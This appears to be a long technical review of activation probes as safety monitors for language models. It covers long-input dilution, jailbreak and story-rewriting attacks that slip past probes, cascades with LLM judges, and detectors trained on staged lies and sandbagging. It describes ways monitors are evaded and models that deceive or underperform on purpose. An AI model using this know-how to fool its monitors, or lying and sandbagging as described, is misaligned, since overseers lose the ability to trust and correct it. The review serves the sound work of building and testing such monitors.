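Some guard models use a similar method on larger pieces of text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that divides an input into overlapping windows and flags the whole input if it judges any window unsafe. With windows of 1,024 tokens that advance by 512, a 900,000-token input has about 1,757 windows. If the guard wrongly flagged one harmless window in a thousand, independently each time, it would flag 83% of harmless inputs of that length. An operator therefore needs to measure false alarms on whole inputs of realistic length, because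 a low rate per window can still produce a high rate per input.

The best way to combine tokens also depends on the task. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used probes to find made-up claims in model answers. For one model, the maximum beat the mean by 8.1 points of AUROC when answers were limited to 256 tokens, and by 12.1 points when the limit was 1,024. But *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), which used texts of at most 512 tokens, got its best results from the final token alone, whose activations can summarise everything before it. AUROC was 0.952 with the final token, 0.885 with a maximum and 0.853 with a mean over all tokens.

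*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also reports lower AUROC with a maximum over tokens in all six of its comparisons. However, those probes were trained on final tokens and then used to score every token, and this mismatch may explain part of the loss. A developer who changes how a probe combines tokens should therefore test it on short inputs too, even if the change was made for long ones.

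### Training on the missing kind of data

Training on long inputs is a more direct remedy. It cut the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, so the design could handle them. But it raised the cost of training 22-fold, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the memory of Google's chips. The rolling-window probe had a weighted error of 2.64% without any long training data, close to the 2.38% of the attention probe trained on long inputs.

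Another probe reached 2.53%. Its design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Kramár and colleagues trained the final probe only on short data, but AlphaEvolve had used some long inputs to score the candidate designs. So the result is weaker evidence that a design chosen without any long data would handle long prompts.

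Training on long inputs did little for the other shifts. The attention probe still missed 29% of multi-turn attacks with this training, compared with 36% without it. The rolling-window probe missed 26%. A version of the linear probe that takes the maximum of a running average missed only 5%, but it also flagged 75% of the multi-turn hard negatives, so it apparently couldn't distinguish attacks from legitimate conversations about security. The published percentages are consistent with a set of only 61 hard negatives. The training data included 41 multi-turn attacks, which evidently weren't enough.

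The researchers also tried to improve each probe by training it 100 times from different random starting points and keeping the version with the lowest validation error. This reduced test error by a median of only 0.3 points. For one probe, the version they kept had a test error of 4.5%, while the best of the 100 had 2.2%. Some of that gap is luck, because picking the lowest of 100 test errors favors versions that happened to do well on the test set. But the validation data also contained no long prompts, jailbreaks or multi-turn conversations, so the researchers couldn't use it to tell which versions would handle those inputs.

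### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Even the rolling-window probe would produce too many false alarms to be relied on alone. It flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and caught 91.4% of short attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about 12% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

Running a second language model on every prompt is an expensive alternative. Probes cost over 10,000 times less, because Gemini has already computed the activations in order to answer. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade, in which a cheap classifier decides the easy cases and passes the rest to a costly one. It uses two thresholds, $t_0$ and $t_1$, on the probe's score $f$:

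$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } f \leq t_0 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } t_0 < f < t_1 \\ \text{attack} & \text{if } f \geq t_1 \end{cases}$$

To find good thresholds, one can start by sending every prompt to the language model and then let the probe take over the prompts with the most extreme scores. If the probe decides that the $k$ lowest-scoring prompts are harmless, the total error changes by

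$$L(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\ell_i^{-} - \ell_i^{\text{LLM}}\right)$$

where $\ell_i^{-}$ is the weighted error from calling prompt $i$ harmless and $\ell_i^{\text{LLM}}$ is the error from using the language model's verdict. A matching sum covers the highest-scoring prompts. At each step the probe takes over prompts from whichever end adds less error per call saved. When the probe is right about a prompt and the language model is wrong, the error actually falls, so a cascade can be more accurate than either classifier alone.

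Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade combining the rolling-window probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. They give the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one part of the paper and about 3% in another.

The gain in accuracy is uncertain. The researchers found the best cascades by trying thresholds on the test data itself, which tends to make the results look too good, though they argue that the risk is small because they varied so little. Most of the error bars also overlap. Those for the probes show how much the result might change with another 100 training runs but leave out the uncertainty from a limited test set, whereas those for Flash show only that uncertainty, which by itself puts Flash's 2.04% error between roughly 1.7% and 2.4%.

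The cost saving is much better supported than the accuracy gain. The paper says that one probe outperformed all the language models, but in its results, Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) did better than every probe. The best probes beat the smaller Flash-Lite, which missed 55% of long attacks, so using a language model doesn't guarantee protection against long inputs.

A cascade also can't correct the probe's confident errors. If averaging gives a long attack the same low score as a harmless prompt, the score falls below $t_0$ and the cascade doesn't send the attack to the language model. Operators therefore need to check some of the prompts that the probe confidently passes, as well as the uncertain ones.

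Google has used this work to deploy probes for cyber misuse in Gemini. Unlike Anthropic's account of its month-long shadow deployment, the paper gives no error rates from live use. The closest substitute is the false positive rate on ordinary short prompts, which include real traffic. A cascade could also send a different share of prompts to the language model in deployment, where attacks are much rarer than in the test.

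### Disguised attacks

For the jailbreak test, the researchers disguised the short test attacks with known methods, such as adding a special string of characters. The attention and rolling-window probes each missed about 2.4% of the disguised attacks, even though they had never trained on jailbreaks. Flash, a general language model, missed 8.7%, and the mean linear probe missed 70%.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story, however, the rolling-window probe missed 42% of the prompts, Pro missed 34% and Flash missed 21%. Another probe missed only 4%, but it also flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts, too many for practical use. Rewriting can also make a harmful request harmless, in which case a classifier would be right to let it through. The researchers therefore had a language model check that Gemini's answer to the rewritten prompt was at least as harmful as the answer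 a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original request.

They also tried giving the attacking model feedback on its failed attempts, but this worked no better than repeating the first attempt. Using AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. If every attempt on every request had an independent 26% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed 95% of the time. The true figure would be lower because some requests are harder to disguise than others. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

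## Probes for high-stakes conversations trained on GPT-4o's examples

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained their probes entirely on synthetic data from OpenAI's GPT-4o, whereas Google DeepMind's probes learned mostly from attacks that experts had chosen. The probes use the activations of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a language model's output could have serious consequences. A conversation doesn't have to be malicious to count, so a request for medical or investment advice may qualify.

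### Telltale words

When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the messages relied too much on particular words. A classifier trained on them could do well by looking for words like "emergency" and "trivial", without learning anything about the stakes.

They replaced the single request with three steps. In the first, GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same subject, type of user and kind of impact. For example, with the environment as the subject, teachers and students as the users, and permanent harm as the impact, it described a class that finds a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea and another class whose composting project is losing momentum. In the second step, GPT-4o wrote a message for each situation. They told it to use the same tone, language and length in both messages and to make them as similar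 as the situations allowed. Matching the pairs this way makes it harder for a student classifier to separate high-stakes from low-stakes messages by subject or tone.

Finally, GPT-4o rated each message's stakes from 1 to 10, along with its own confidence, and the researchers dropped messages with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses how often words occur but not their order, and used it to remove the messages whose stakes were easiest to predict from individual words. This left 8,000 messages in English, Hindi, German and French.

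Even after filtering, most labels could apparently still be predicted from the words alone. The researchers report that a bag-of-words classifier was 88.9% accurate on their training data, which seems to mean the filtered set. Words such as "crisis" and "crucial" were associated with high stakes, and "minor" and "delightful" with low stakes.

The probes did learn more than the telltale words. A classifier based on word frequencies, trained on the same messages, did much worse than the best probe on text from other sources. The probes also performed well when trained on one language, tone, length or style and tested on another. But the researchers had varied those features on purpose, while the telltale words were an unintended side effect.

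In hand-written tests, a single word could still make the probe misclassify a message. It classified a message about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". It also missed some prompts that used ethical language to advocate unethical acts, such as "responsible money laundering". Its score could fall when a harmful request followed a harmless one, for example when a prompt asked for a travel itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions for harassing people in the street. This looks like a mild form of the dilution that made some of the Gemini probes fail on long prompts.

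### Six test sets from other sources

The researchers tested the probes on six existing datasets:

| Dataset | Texts | Test items | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with a language model, many involving harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts written to elicit harmful behaviour | 1,513 | 23 |
| ToolACE | Machine-written records of a model using tools | 734 | 804 |
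| MT Samples | Doctors' transcribed reports | 604 | 785 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 |

The texts in these six datasets differ greatly from the training messages, which averaged 99 tokens. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, used here to measure the difference in word use, was between 0.82 and 2.50 for the six datasets and 0.02 for held-out synthetic messages. The datasets are therefore a much harder test than more text from GPT-4o would be.

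The test datasets still don't represent deployment traffic. ToolACE is synthetic, and the medical reports and social media posts are real but weren't written to a chatbot. The two datasets of prompts and conversations with language models focus on harmful requests, which are a small part of what ordinary users send.

The researchers also used separate examples from four of the test datasets to choose the best probe design. Only Aya Redteaming and Mental Health were not used during development. The best designs had an AUROC of about 0.90 on Aya, but on Mental Health they did worse than almost every language model in the comparison, and the researchers don't know why.

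### From an AUROC of 0.91 to a recall of 43%

McKenzie reported a mean AUROC above 0.91 on "diverse, out-of-distribution, real-world data" in the abstract of a workshop talk with the same title as the paper. The paper gives 0.916, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. This loss is real, but much smaller than the one Abbasi and colleagues found for their word-frequency classifier, which fell almost to chance.

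At a strict threshold, with a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes items. The best language-model baseline, Llama-3.3-70B prompted to judge the stakes, caught 55%. The probe needs about one-millionth as much computation as language-model monitors of similar accuracy.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is high-stakes. The probe's precision would be

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.43}{0.001 \times 0.43 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 4\%$$

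In 100,000 conversations, the probe would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and raise 999 false alarms. The prompted Llama model would catch 55, with a precision of about 5%, so switching to this larger model wouldn't solve the problem of false alarms.

A base rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too low for a class this broad, since people often ask chatbots about their health and money. If 5% of conversations were high-stakes, the same probe would have a precision of 69%, but its recall would still be 43%.

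McKenzie and colleagues accept that neither the probes nor most of the baselines could work alone where false alarms affect users. They propose using the probe as a first filter that passes the conversations it flags to a larger classifier. The probe would run at a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, where its recall is much higher, so the larger classifier would have to read at least a fifth of low-stakes conversations.

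The 43% figure is also less precise than it looks, because a handful of items determine the threshold. Half the items in each test set are low-stakes, 270 in Mental Health and 43 in MTS Dialog, so a false positive rate of 1% allows about three false alarms in the first and less than one in the second. The threshold also comes from the test data, so an operator would need labelled low-stakes traffic to reproduce it.

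In the Mental Health dataset, the probes wrongly flagged very short posts, such as "What's the schedule?", as high-stakes. In ToolACE, they missed many high-stakes items because the stakes depended on the setting. Looking up a share price, for instance, is routine for most people, but a wrong answer could be costly for a financial company that trades on it.

### Who decided what was high-stakes

The texts in five of the datasets are real, but GPT-4o labeled them. It rated the test items with the same prompt it had used to filter the training messages, and the researchers again dropped items that were ambiguous or that it rated with low confidence. They then balanced each dataset so that half the items were high-stakes.

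Balancing does the least harm, because the precision formula can correct for a different base rate. But no formula can correct for dropping the ambiguous items, because the probe must still score them in real traffic. Suppose 10% of conversations are ambiguous and the probe flags a fifth of those. These flags would make up 2% of all traffic, twice what an operator would expect from a 1% false positive rate. Whether they count as false alarms would depend on the reviewer.

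Like ordinary text classifiers, probes tested against their teacher's labels are marked correct when they repeat the teacher's mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may simply copy GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes", and they defend the labels in two ways.

There is only weak evidence for one defence of the labels, that they correlate with some dangerous behaviour others had identified independently. The researchers compared GPT-4o's stakes ratings with measures of deception by Llama and found a clear positive correlation on the datasets for lying and for deliberate underperformance, no clear correlation on two others, and a negative correlation on a dataset about concealing rule violations from an auditor. They describe the relationship as very unclear.

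The other defence, a manual check, is better. Members of the team rated a random sample from each test set, with two people rating each item. They agreed with GPT-4o's label 86.7% of the time but with one another only 77.6% of the time. It may seem odd that people agreed more with a machine than with each other, but this is what one would expect if GPT-4o is usually right and people make occasional, unrelated mistakes. If each person is right with probability $h$, and GPT-4o with probability $g$, all independently, then

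$$P(\text{two people agree}) = h^2 + (1-h)^2$$

$$P(\text{a person agrees with GPT-4o}) = gh + (1-g)(1-h)$$

The observed rates imply that $h$ is about 87% and $g$ about 99%. These estimates are rough because the team seems to have rated only about 40 items in most datasets and fewer in Aya Redteaming, judging by the margins of error. They also depend on people and GPT-4o not making the same mistakes.

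The check therefore gives decent support for the labels on the items that remained after filtering, but not for labels on ambiguous items, which the team had already removed. The raters were the researchers themselves, who knew what they meant by "high-stakes", so moderators at another company might agree with GPT-4o less often. On Aya Redteaming, where many prompts depend on cultural knowledge, agreement with GPT-4o fell to 75%, and agreement between raters fell to 58%.

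Even a few wrong labels can distort recall at a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose 2% of the items labelled low-stakes are really high-stakes, and the probe correctly gives them all very high scores. To keep the measured false positive rate at 1%, the threshold must be high enough to exclude half of these items. The higher threshold lowers measured recall, so the probe is penalised for scoring the mislabelled items correctly. True recall could therefore be higher than 43%. It could also be lower, if the probe has learned mistakes that GPT-4o made in both the training and the test labels.

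### Adding a few deployment examples

McKenzie and colleagues next tested how much a small number of examples from the deployment setting would help. They took a probe trained on synthetic data and trained it for 20 more rounds on examples from the same source as a test set, half of them high-stakes. They report in a blog post, *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, that 32 such examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 examples it exceeded 0.97, higher than any of the prompted language models scored.

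Probes trained on both synthetic and deployment examples did better than probes trained only on deployment examples. The advantage shrank as the number of deployment examples grew, but it was still present at 256. A developer who obtains a few hundred deployment examples should therefore keep the synthetic ones in the training set.

The comparison with language models is somewhat unfair, because the researchers didn't give the language models any deployment examples. GPT-4o had also labeled the extra examples, which had gone through the same filtering as the test items. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning how GPT-4o rates medical reports or tool use, which would help an operator only if they agreed with those ratings.

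Real examples of a rare class also take a lot of reading to find. A set of 32 examples needs 16 high-stakes ones. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, someone would have to read about 16,000 random conversations to find them, and about 128,000 for the larger set. At a base rate of 5%, about 320 conversations would be enough for the smaller set. The operator could save time by reading only the conversations the probe flags, but the resulting set would include few examples of the kind the probe misses.

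### Describing the deployment setting to the generator

A developer without deployment examples may still know what the traffic will look like. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, tested whether describing that traffic to the generator helps. The study used probes on Google's Gemma-3-27B and three classes of conversation: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training data, and the study trained probes on 10 to 590 examples from each.

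The general prompt contained a definition of the class and one example. The detailed prompt added a paragraph listing the kinds of conversation in the test sets, such as a doctor taking a patient's history or an agent with access to tools. The table gives the mean AUROC on the test sets, averaged over the four generators:

| Class | General prompt, 80 examples | General prompt, 590 examples | Detailed prompt, 80 examples | Detailed prompt, 590 examples |
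|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Harmful reply | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

For high-stakes situations, 80 examples from the detailed prompt, which included a paragraph of description, gave a better probe than 590 from the general prompt. This was true for each of the four generators. The description also helped a lot with instruction following but made almost no difference for harmful replies.

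Training on more examples generated from the general prompt sometimes made a probe worse. With Llama-3.3-70B as the generator, AUROC for instruction following peaked at 0.78 with 80 examples and fell to 0.71 with 590. This is probably because the probe was learning features of the generated text that didn't carry over to the test sets.

Filtering mattered far less than the description. In a separate experiment, Checkervarty removed the examples that a bag-of-words classifier classified most easily and saw no measurable change in AUROC. The data came from an adversarial method in which a language model writes conversations that the current probe misclassifies. Such data probably contain fewer telltale words even before filtering, so McKenzie and colleagues' filter may still have been useful on their data.

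The gains from the detailed prompt are probably close to the best a developer could get, because Checkervarty wrote the descriptions knowing how the test sets were built. The description for medical reports even names typical procedures. A developer who describes future traffic from memory will leave things out. When Checkervarty shortened the description to one sentence about the situation and one for each label, the probes did nearly as well on eight of the fourteen test sets. On four others they did clearly worse, by up to 0.23, because the short version omitted a feature that the label depended on.

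For every probe in the main experiment, including those trained on data from the general prompt, real labelled examples from the same sources as the test items determined when training stopped. A developer without real examples couldn't choose the stopping point this way, so their probe might have a lower AUROC.

The high-stakes test sets were four of McKenzie and colleagues' sets, labelled by GPT-4o. None of the four generators was GPT-4o, so the AUROC of 0.93 is some evidence that several language models share a meaning of "high-stakes". This makes it less likely that the earlier probes had merely learned one model's peculiar view.

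ToolACE is an exception. Even with the detailed prompt, the average AUROC on it was 0.80 with 80 examples and 0.82 with 590. Claude Opus 5 checked contested ToolACE items and rejected about a fifth of their labels. But random labelling mistakes can't explain the low score, because probes trained on real ToolACE examples with GPT-4o's labels were approaching an AUROC of about 0.99. Either GPT-4o's ratings of tool use differ consistently from the other models' ratings, or the dataset has patterns that the description left out. In both cases, training on real examples would raise the score without necessarily making the probe better at recognising high stakes.

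### How much synthetic data is enough

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on 8,000 messages, which may have been many more than they needed. In Checkervarty's experiments with detailed prompts, the high-stakes probes levelled off after 110 to 170 examples, meaning that each later doubling of the data added at most 0.01 to the AUROC. For harmful replies, the probes for three of the four generators levelled off within 170 examples and the fourth at 350. For instruction following, two levelled off at 350 and two were still improving at 590.

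To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with the function

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (n/m)^{-k}}$$

Here $A(n)$ is the AUROC with $n$ examples, $L$ is the starting level, $U$ is the level the curve approaches, $k$ sets how steeply it rises, and $m$ is the number of examples that gives half of the total gain. The median $m$ was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instruction following. The generator, monitored model and prompt explained less than 10% of the variation in $m$, while the class and the test set explained 42% to 45%.

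The difference comes from how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation works on another. When Checkervarty trained a probe only on the kind of conversation it would be tested on, the probe needed about 7 examples to make half its gain for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and about 11 for instruction following. So no class was much harder than the others within a single kind of conversation. But a probe trained on one kind of generated high-stakes conversation had a median AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction following.

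An assistant can fail to follow instructions in many ways, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a document it was told to use, or repeating its answer to an earlier question. Probes trained on real examples of unjustified refusals did barely better than chance at detecting the other kinds of failure. High-stakes medical reports and high-stakes chats apparently have more in common in the model's activations than these kinds of failure do.

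Checkervarty turns this into a rule for budgeting. The developer lists the $K$ kinds of conversation that the class covers, generates examples of each, and measures the AUROC $T$ of probes trained on one kind and tested on the others. The amount of data needed for the mixed set, as a multiple of the amount needed for one kind, is then roughly

$$\hat{R} = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

If the kinds are interchangeable, $T$ and the multiple are both 1. If they have nothing in common, $T$ is 0.5 (chance) and the developer needs $K$ times as much data. The measurement requires no deployment traffic, but the rule was less reliable on generated data. It came within a factor of two of the measured multiple on twelve of fourteen test sets with real examples and eight of thirteen with generated ones. For instruction following, its median estimate on generated data was 3.0, but the measured median was 6.3, so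 a developer who relied on it would have generated about half as much data as the probe needed.

Generating more text also doesn't fully close the gap to real data. For high-stakes situations, probes trained on 80 examples from the detailed prompt had an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 80 real examples. With 590 of each, the real examples did better, at 0.96 compared with 0.93. The multilingual experiments with ordinary text classifiers showed a similar pattern. The gap was larger for instruction following, where 300 real examples reached 0.97 and 590 generated ones reached 0.84. Once the improvement from adding generated examples levels off, a developer would gain more from describing the traffic better, or from finding a few dozen real examples, than from generating another thousand.

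## Probes trained on staged examples of deception and other model behaviour

A probe for high-stakes conversations is meant to detect a property of the situation, which a person can usually judge by reading the text. Other probes are meant to detect behaviour by the model they monitor, such as lying or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Developers have few natural examples of such behaviour, so they mostly train these probes on staged ones.

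### Where the examples come from

Text that the monitored model produced itself is on-policy, and text by another model or a person is off-policy. Developers can obtain a lie in four ways:

| Kind of example | How the lie comes about | What the label rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | The model lies in ordinary use | Someone finds the reply and checks it |
| Incentivised | The scenario gives the model a reason to lie but doesn't tell it to | A person or another model compares the reply with known facts |
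| Instructed | The prompt tells the model to lie | Often just the instruction |
| Off-policy | Someone else writes the lie and the monitored model reads it | The author wrote it to order |

Off-policy examples take the least effort to create. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes, one of which was trained on true and false statements that researchers had inserted into a conversation as if the model had written them.

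### Why a staged lie may look different inside the model

A language model computes its activations at each token from the text up to that point. With weights $\theta$ and tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activations at token $t$ are

$$h_t = f_\theta(x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

This formula doesn't include the text's author, so a model has the same activations when it reads someone else's reply as when it writes that reply itself after the same prompt. Off-policy examples, which the monitored model didn't write, can still mislead a probe because other authors write replies that the model would seldom produce. The probe may then learn what distinguishes those authors' lies from their honest replies.

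An instruction to lie is part of the text, so it affects the activations of every token after it. If all the lies in the training data follow such an instruction and all the honest replies follow an instruction to be honest, a probe can separate them perfectly by detecting the instruction, which is usually absent in deployment. And if a model has learned to lie through further training, $\theta$ has changed, so even text like the probe's training data may produce unfamiliar activations.

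A staged lie may not be an example of the behaviour the developer fears. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They argue that a model told to play a dishonest character may only be following instructions within a fiction. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned an automatic response to the name. A prompt can also seem to change what the model believes, and if it does, the model's false statement is sincere. They think researchers lack examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception, so they can't yet test whether a probe detects it.

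### Changing only the author of the text

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how a lie detector performs when its training and test data come from different authors. The study used DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 scenarios in which an AI assistant knows a sensitive fact and a user asks a question. Each scenario has a truthful and a deceptive reply, written by people or by leading commercial models. For an on-policy version, Llama models wrote their own pairs of replies, and the researchers kept those that an LLM judge confirmed.

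Linear probes trained and tested on off-policy replies flagged under 3% of truthful replies at 90% recall, for all models above 1 billion parameters. But a probe trained on off-policy replies and run on the 8-billion-parameter Llama's own replies flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high recall.

On-policy training data isn't always better, though. For the 70-billion-parameter model, performance dropped mainly because the training and test data didn't match. A probe trained on the model's own replies and tested on off-policy ones did almost as badly as a probe with the opposite mismatch. At recalls up to 90%, false alarms were about as rare when both sets were on-policy as when both were off-policy.

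Part of it may have come from how each probe rescaled activations. The probe trained on off-policy replies rescaled each feature separately, based on its training data, while the on-policy probe divided all features by one number. The researchers used the single number where they expected activations to differ in size between training and test data, so the separate rescaling may have made the off-policy probe more fragile.

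The researchers also set each threshold to reach a chosen recall, so a mismatch showed up as false alarms. An operator without labelled lies can't set a threshold this way. If they use one carried over from the training data, the same mismatch could instead cause the probe to miss lies.

### Lies that nobody asked for

Most of the lies in the on-policy data were instructed. Among the deceptive replies in the test set, only 271 of 2,979 from the 8-billion-parameter model and 122 of 2,928 from the 70-billion-parameter model came without an instruction to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored the two groups separately, using the probability that a lie gets a higher score than the truthful reply to the same prompt. For instructed lies this was between 0.90 and 1.00. For uninstructed lies it was much lower:

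| Monitored model | Probe trained on off-policy replies | Probe trained on the model's own replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.72 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the larger model's. The overall AUROC was still 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger, because instructed lies made up over 90% of the total. With 122 lies, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so the larger model's gain from on-policy training is probably real, but the smaller model's could be due to chance.

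Hollinsworth and colleagues caution that these results are not strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the uninstructed lies were subtle. In one example, the assistant tells a religious leader that explosives passed through its checkpoint, using almost the same words as the truthful reply. The label "deceptive" is questionable in that case, although an LLM judge had confirmed it.

Labels are less reliable when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model lies in 5% of its uninstructed replies, and a judge catches every lie but also marks 5% of the honest replies as lies. Nearly half of the replies marked as lies would then be honest, and even a perfect probe would score about 0.76 on this measure. Mislabelling on that scale could explain the 0.72 but is unlikely to explain the 0.53, because a perfect probe would score that low only if about 94% of the replies marked as lies were honest.

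*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports much better transfer. GPT-5 mini wrote scenarios in which Llama-3.1-70B knew a fact and a user asked about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to deceive. Luikham calls deception in the second case "spontaneous", though "incentivised" is more exact. The table gives AUROC and balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies classified as honest.

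| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 100% | 1.000 |
| Incentivised lies | Instructed lies | 98.0% | 0.999 |
| Incentivised lies | Incentivised lies | 93.4% | 0.981 |
| Instructed lies | Incentivised lies | 89.3% | 0.918 |

The perfect score in the first row may partly come from probes detecting the instruction, which also determined the labels. Probes trained on incentivised lies had no such instruction to detect, and their scores barely fell when they were tested on instructed lies. Luikham suggests that incentivised lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that learns to find those can also find the more obvious traces of instructed lies.

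The 89.3% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the best-performing choice of tokens for training and testing. A related probe that had to distinguish between fabrication, omission and honesty did far worse. After training on instructed lies, it correctly classified 99.5% of honest replies to the incentive prompts, but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. In some of these errors, the probe may have mistaken one kind of lie for the other, which would matter less to an operator than classifying a lie as honest.

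### Incentivised lies as a test

A developer who has no examples of natural lies can train a probe on instructed or off-policy examples and test it on incentivised ones. This check assumes that incentivised lies resemble natural lies more closely than the training examples do. If so, a probe that fails on incentivised lies will probably fail on natural ones. Passing is weaker evidence that the probe will work on natural lies, because they may differ from incentivised lies in ways that affect the probe.

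The result also depends heavily on the scenarios. Many of DolusChat's scenarios also give the model an incentive to lie. In one, an assistant must report a shortfall in food deliveries, and managers have already fired another AI system over a similar failure. Yet probes scored close to chance on DolusChat's uninstructed lies and 0.918 on Luikham's. A developer could have passed or failed the same kind of probe depending on which set of scenarios they chose. Neither study included lies from ordinary use, so we can't tell from them which result better predicts how probes would perform in deployment.

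The labels in such tests also need checking. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses three other kinds of lie to test probes trained on instructed lies. In one, a model denies knowing an answer after the user states a harmful intention. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that some labels in this group of tests are wrong, which could make a good probe appear to fail.

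Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, built a different test by training models to lie. One of their models assumes that the user is a woman and chooses French word forms accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. To show that this was a lie and not a reflex, they kept only the replies in which the model's written reasoning revealed the belief. They also checked that the belief affected its answers to new kinds of question. They made 13 such models with seven kinds of hidden behaviour and trained fresh detectors for each, using instructed lies. The table compares the median results with those for instructed lies:

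| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, an earlier design | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Did-You-Lie probe uses the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied, while the Apollo probe uses activations from the original reply. Both had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, but the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, so its threshold must have been badly placed. The researchers had set it to flag 1% of ordinary assistant replies. If the false positive rate stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean a recall of 5%, whereas a balanced accuracy of 0.85 would mean a recall of 71%.

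This probe's developers originally reported a recall of at least 96% with 1% of honest replies flagged. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered recall to 73.2%.

An LLM judge that read the models' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. But the researchers had selected those lies because they were evident from the reasoning, so the test favoured this judge.

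### Behaviours that show in the text and behaviours that depend on intent

Staged examples plausibly work better for some behaviours than for others. A reply that insults the user is an insult regardless of who wrote it, so a staged example contains the same evidence as a natural one, and a reader can check the label. But a wrong answer can be either deliberate sandbagging or an honest mistake. If the words are identical, only the model's internal state can distinguish the two, and a staged example may not reproduce that state.

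The available results only partly support this distinction. High-stakes probes transferred fairly well to text from other sources. But Checkervarty's probes for instruction-following transferred poorly from one kind of failure to another, even though whether a reply follows an instruction is also visible in the text. Many lies are also visible to a reader who knows the facts. The prompts in the DolusChat scenarios contained the facts, yet the probes still missed most of the uninstructed lies.

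*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, or underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify those two. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes. The second team used probes trained on statements that came after an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave clearly higher scores to the model that sandbagged on many tasks, but missed the one that sandbagged only on hacking exercises. They also fired on double negatives, which the first team had taught a harmless model to overuse.

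After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained probes specifically for sandbagging, using transcripts in which a weaker model had been told to underperform. They used these off-policy transcripts, rather than ones from the models under test, for two reasons. Models respond very differently to a prompt telling them to sandbag, so the same prompt wouldn't give comparable examples from each. More importantly, the researchers had no tasks on which they could be sure that a suspect model was trying its best. If it was already sandbagging in the examples labelled honest, a probe would learn to treat those activations as normal. Off-policy examples avoid this risk but increase the distribution shift.

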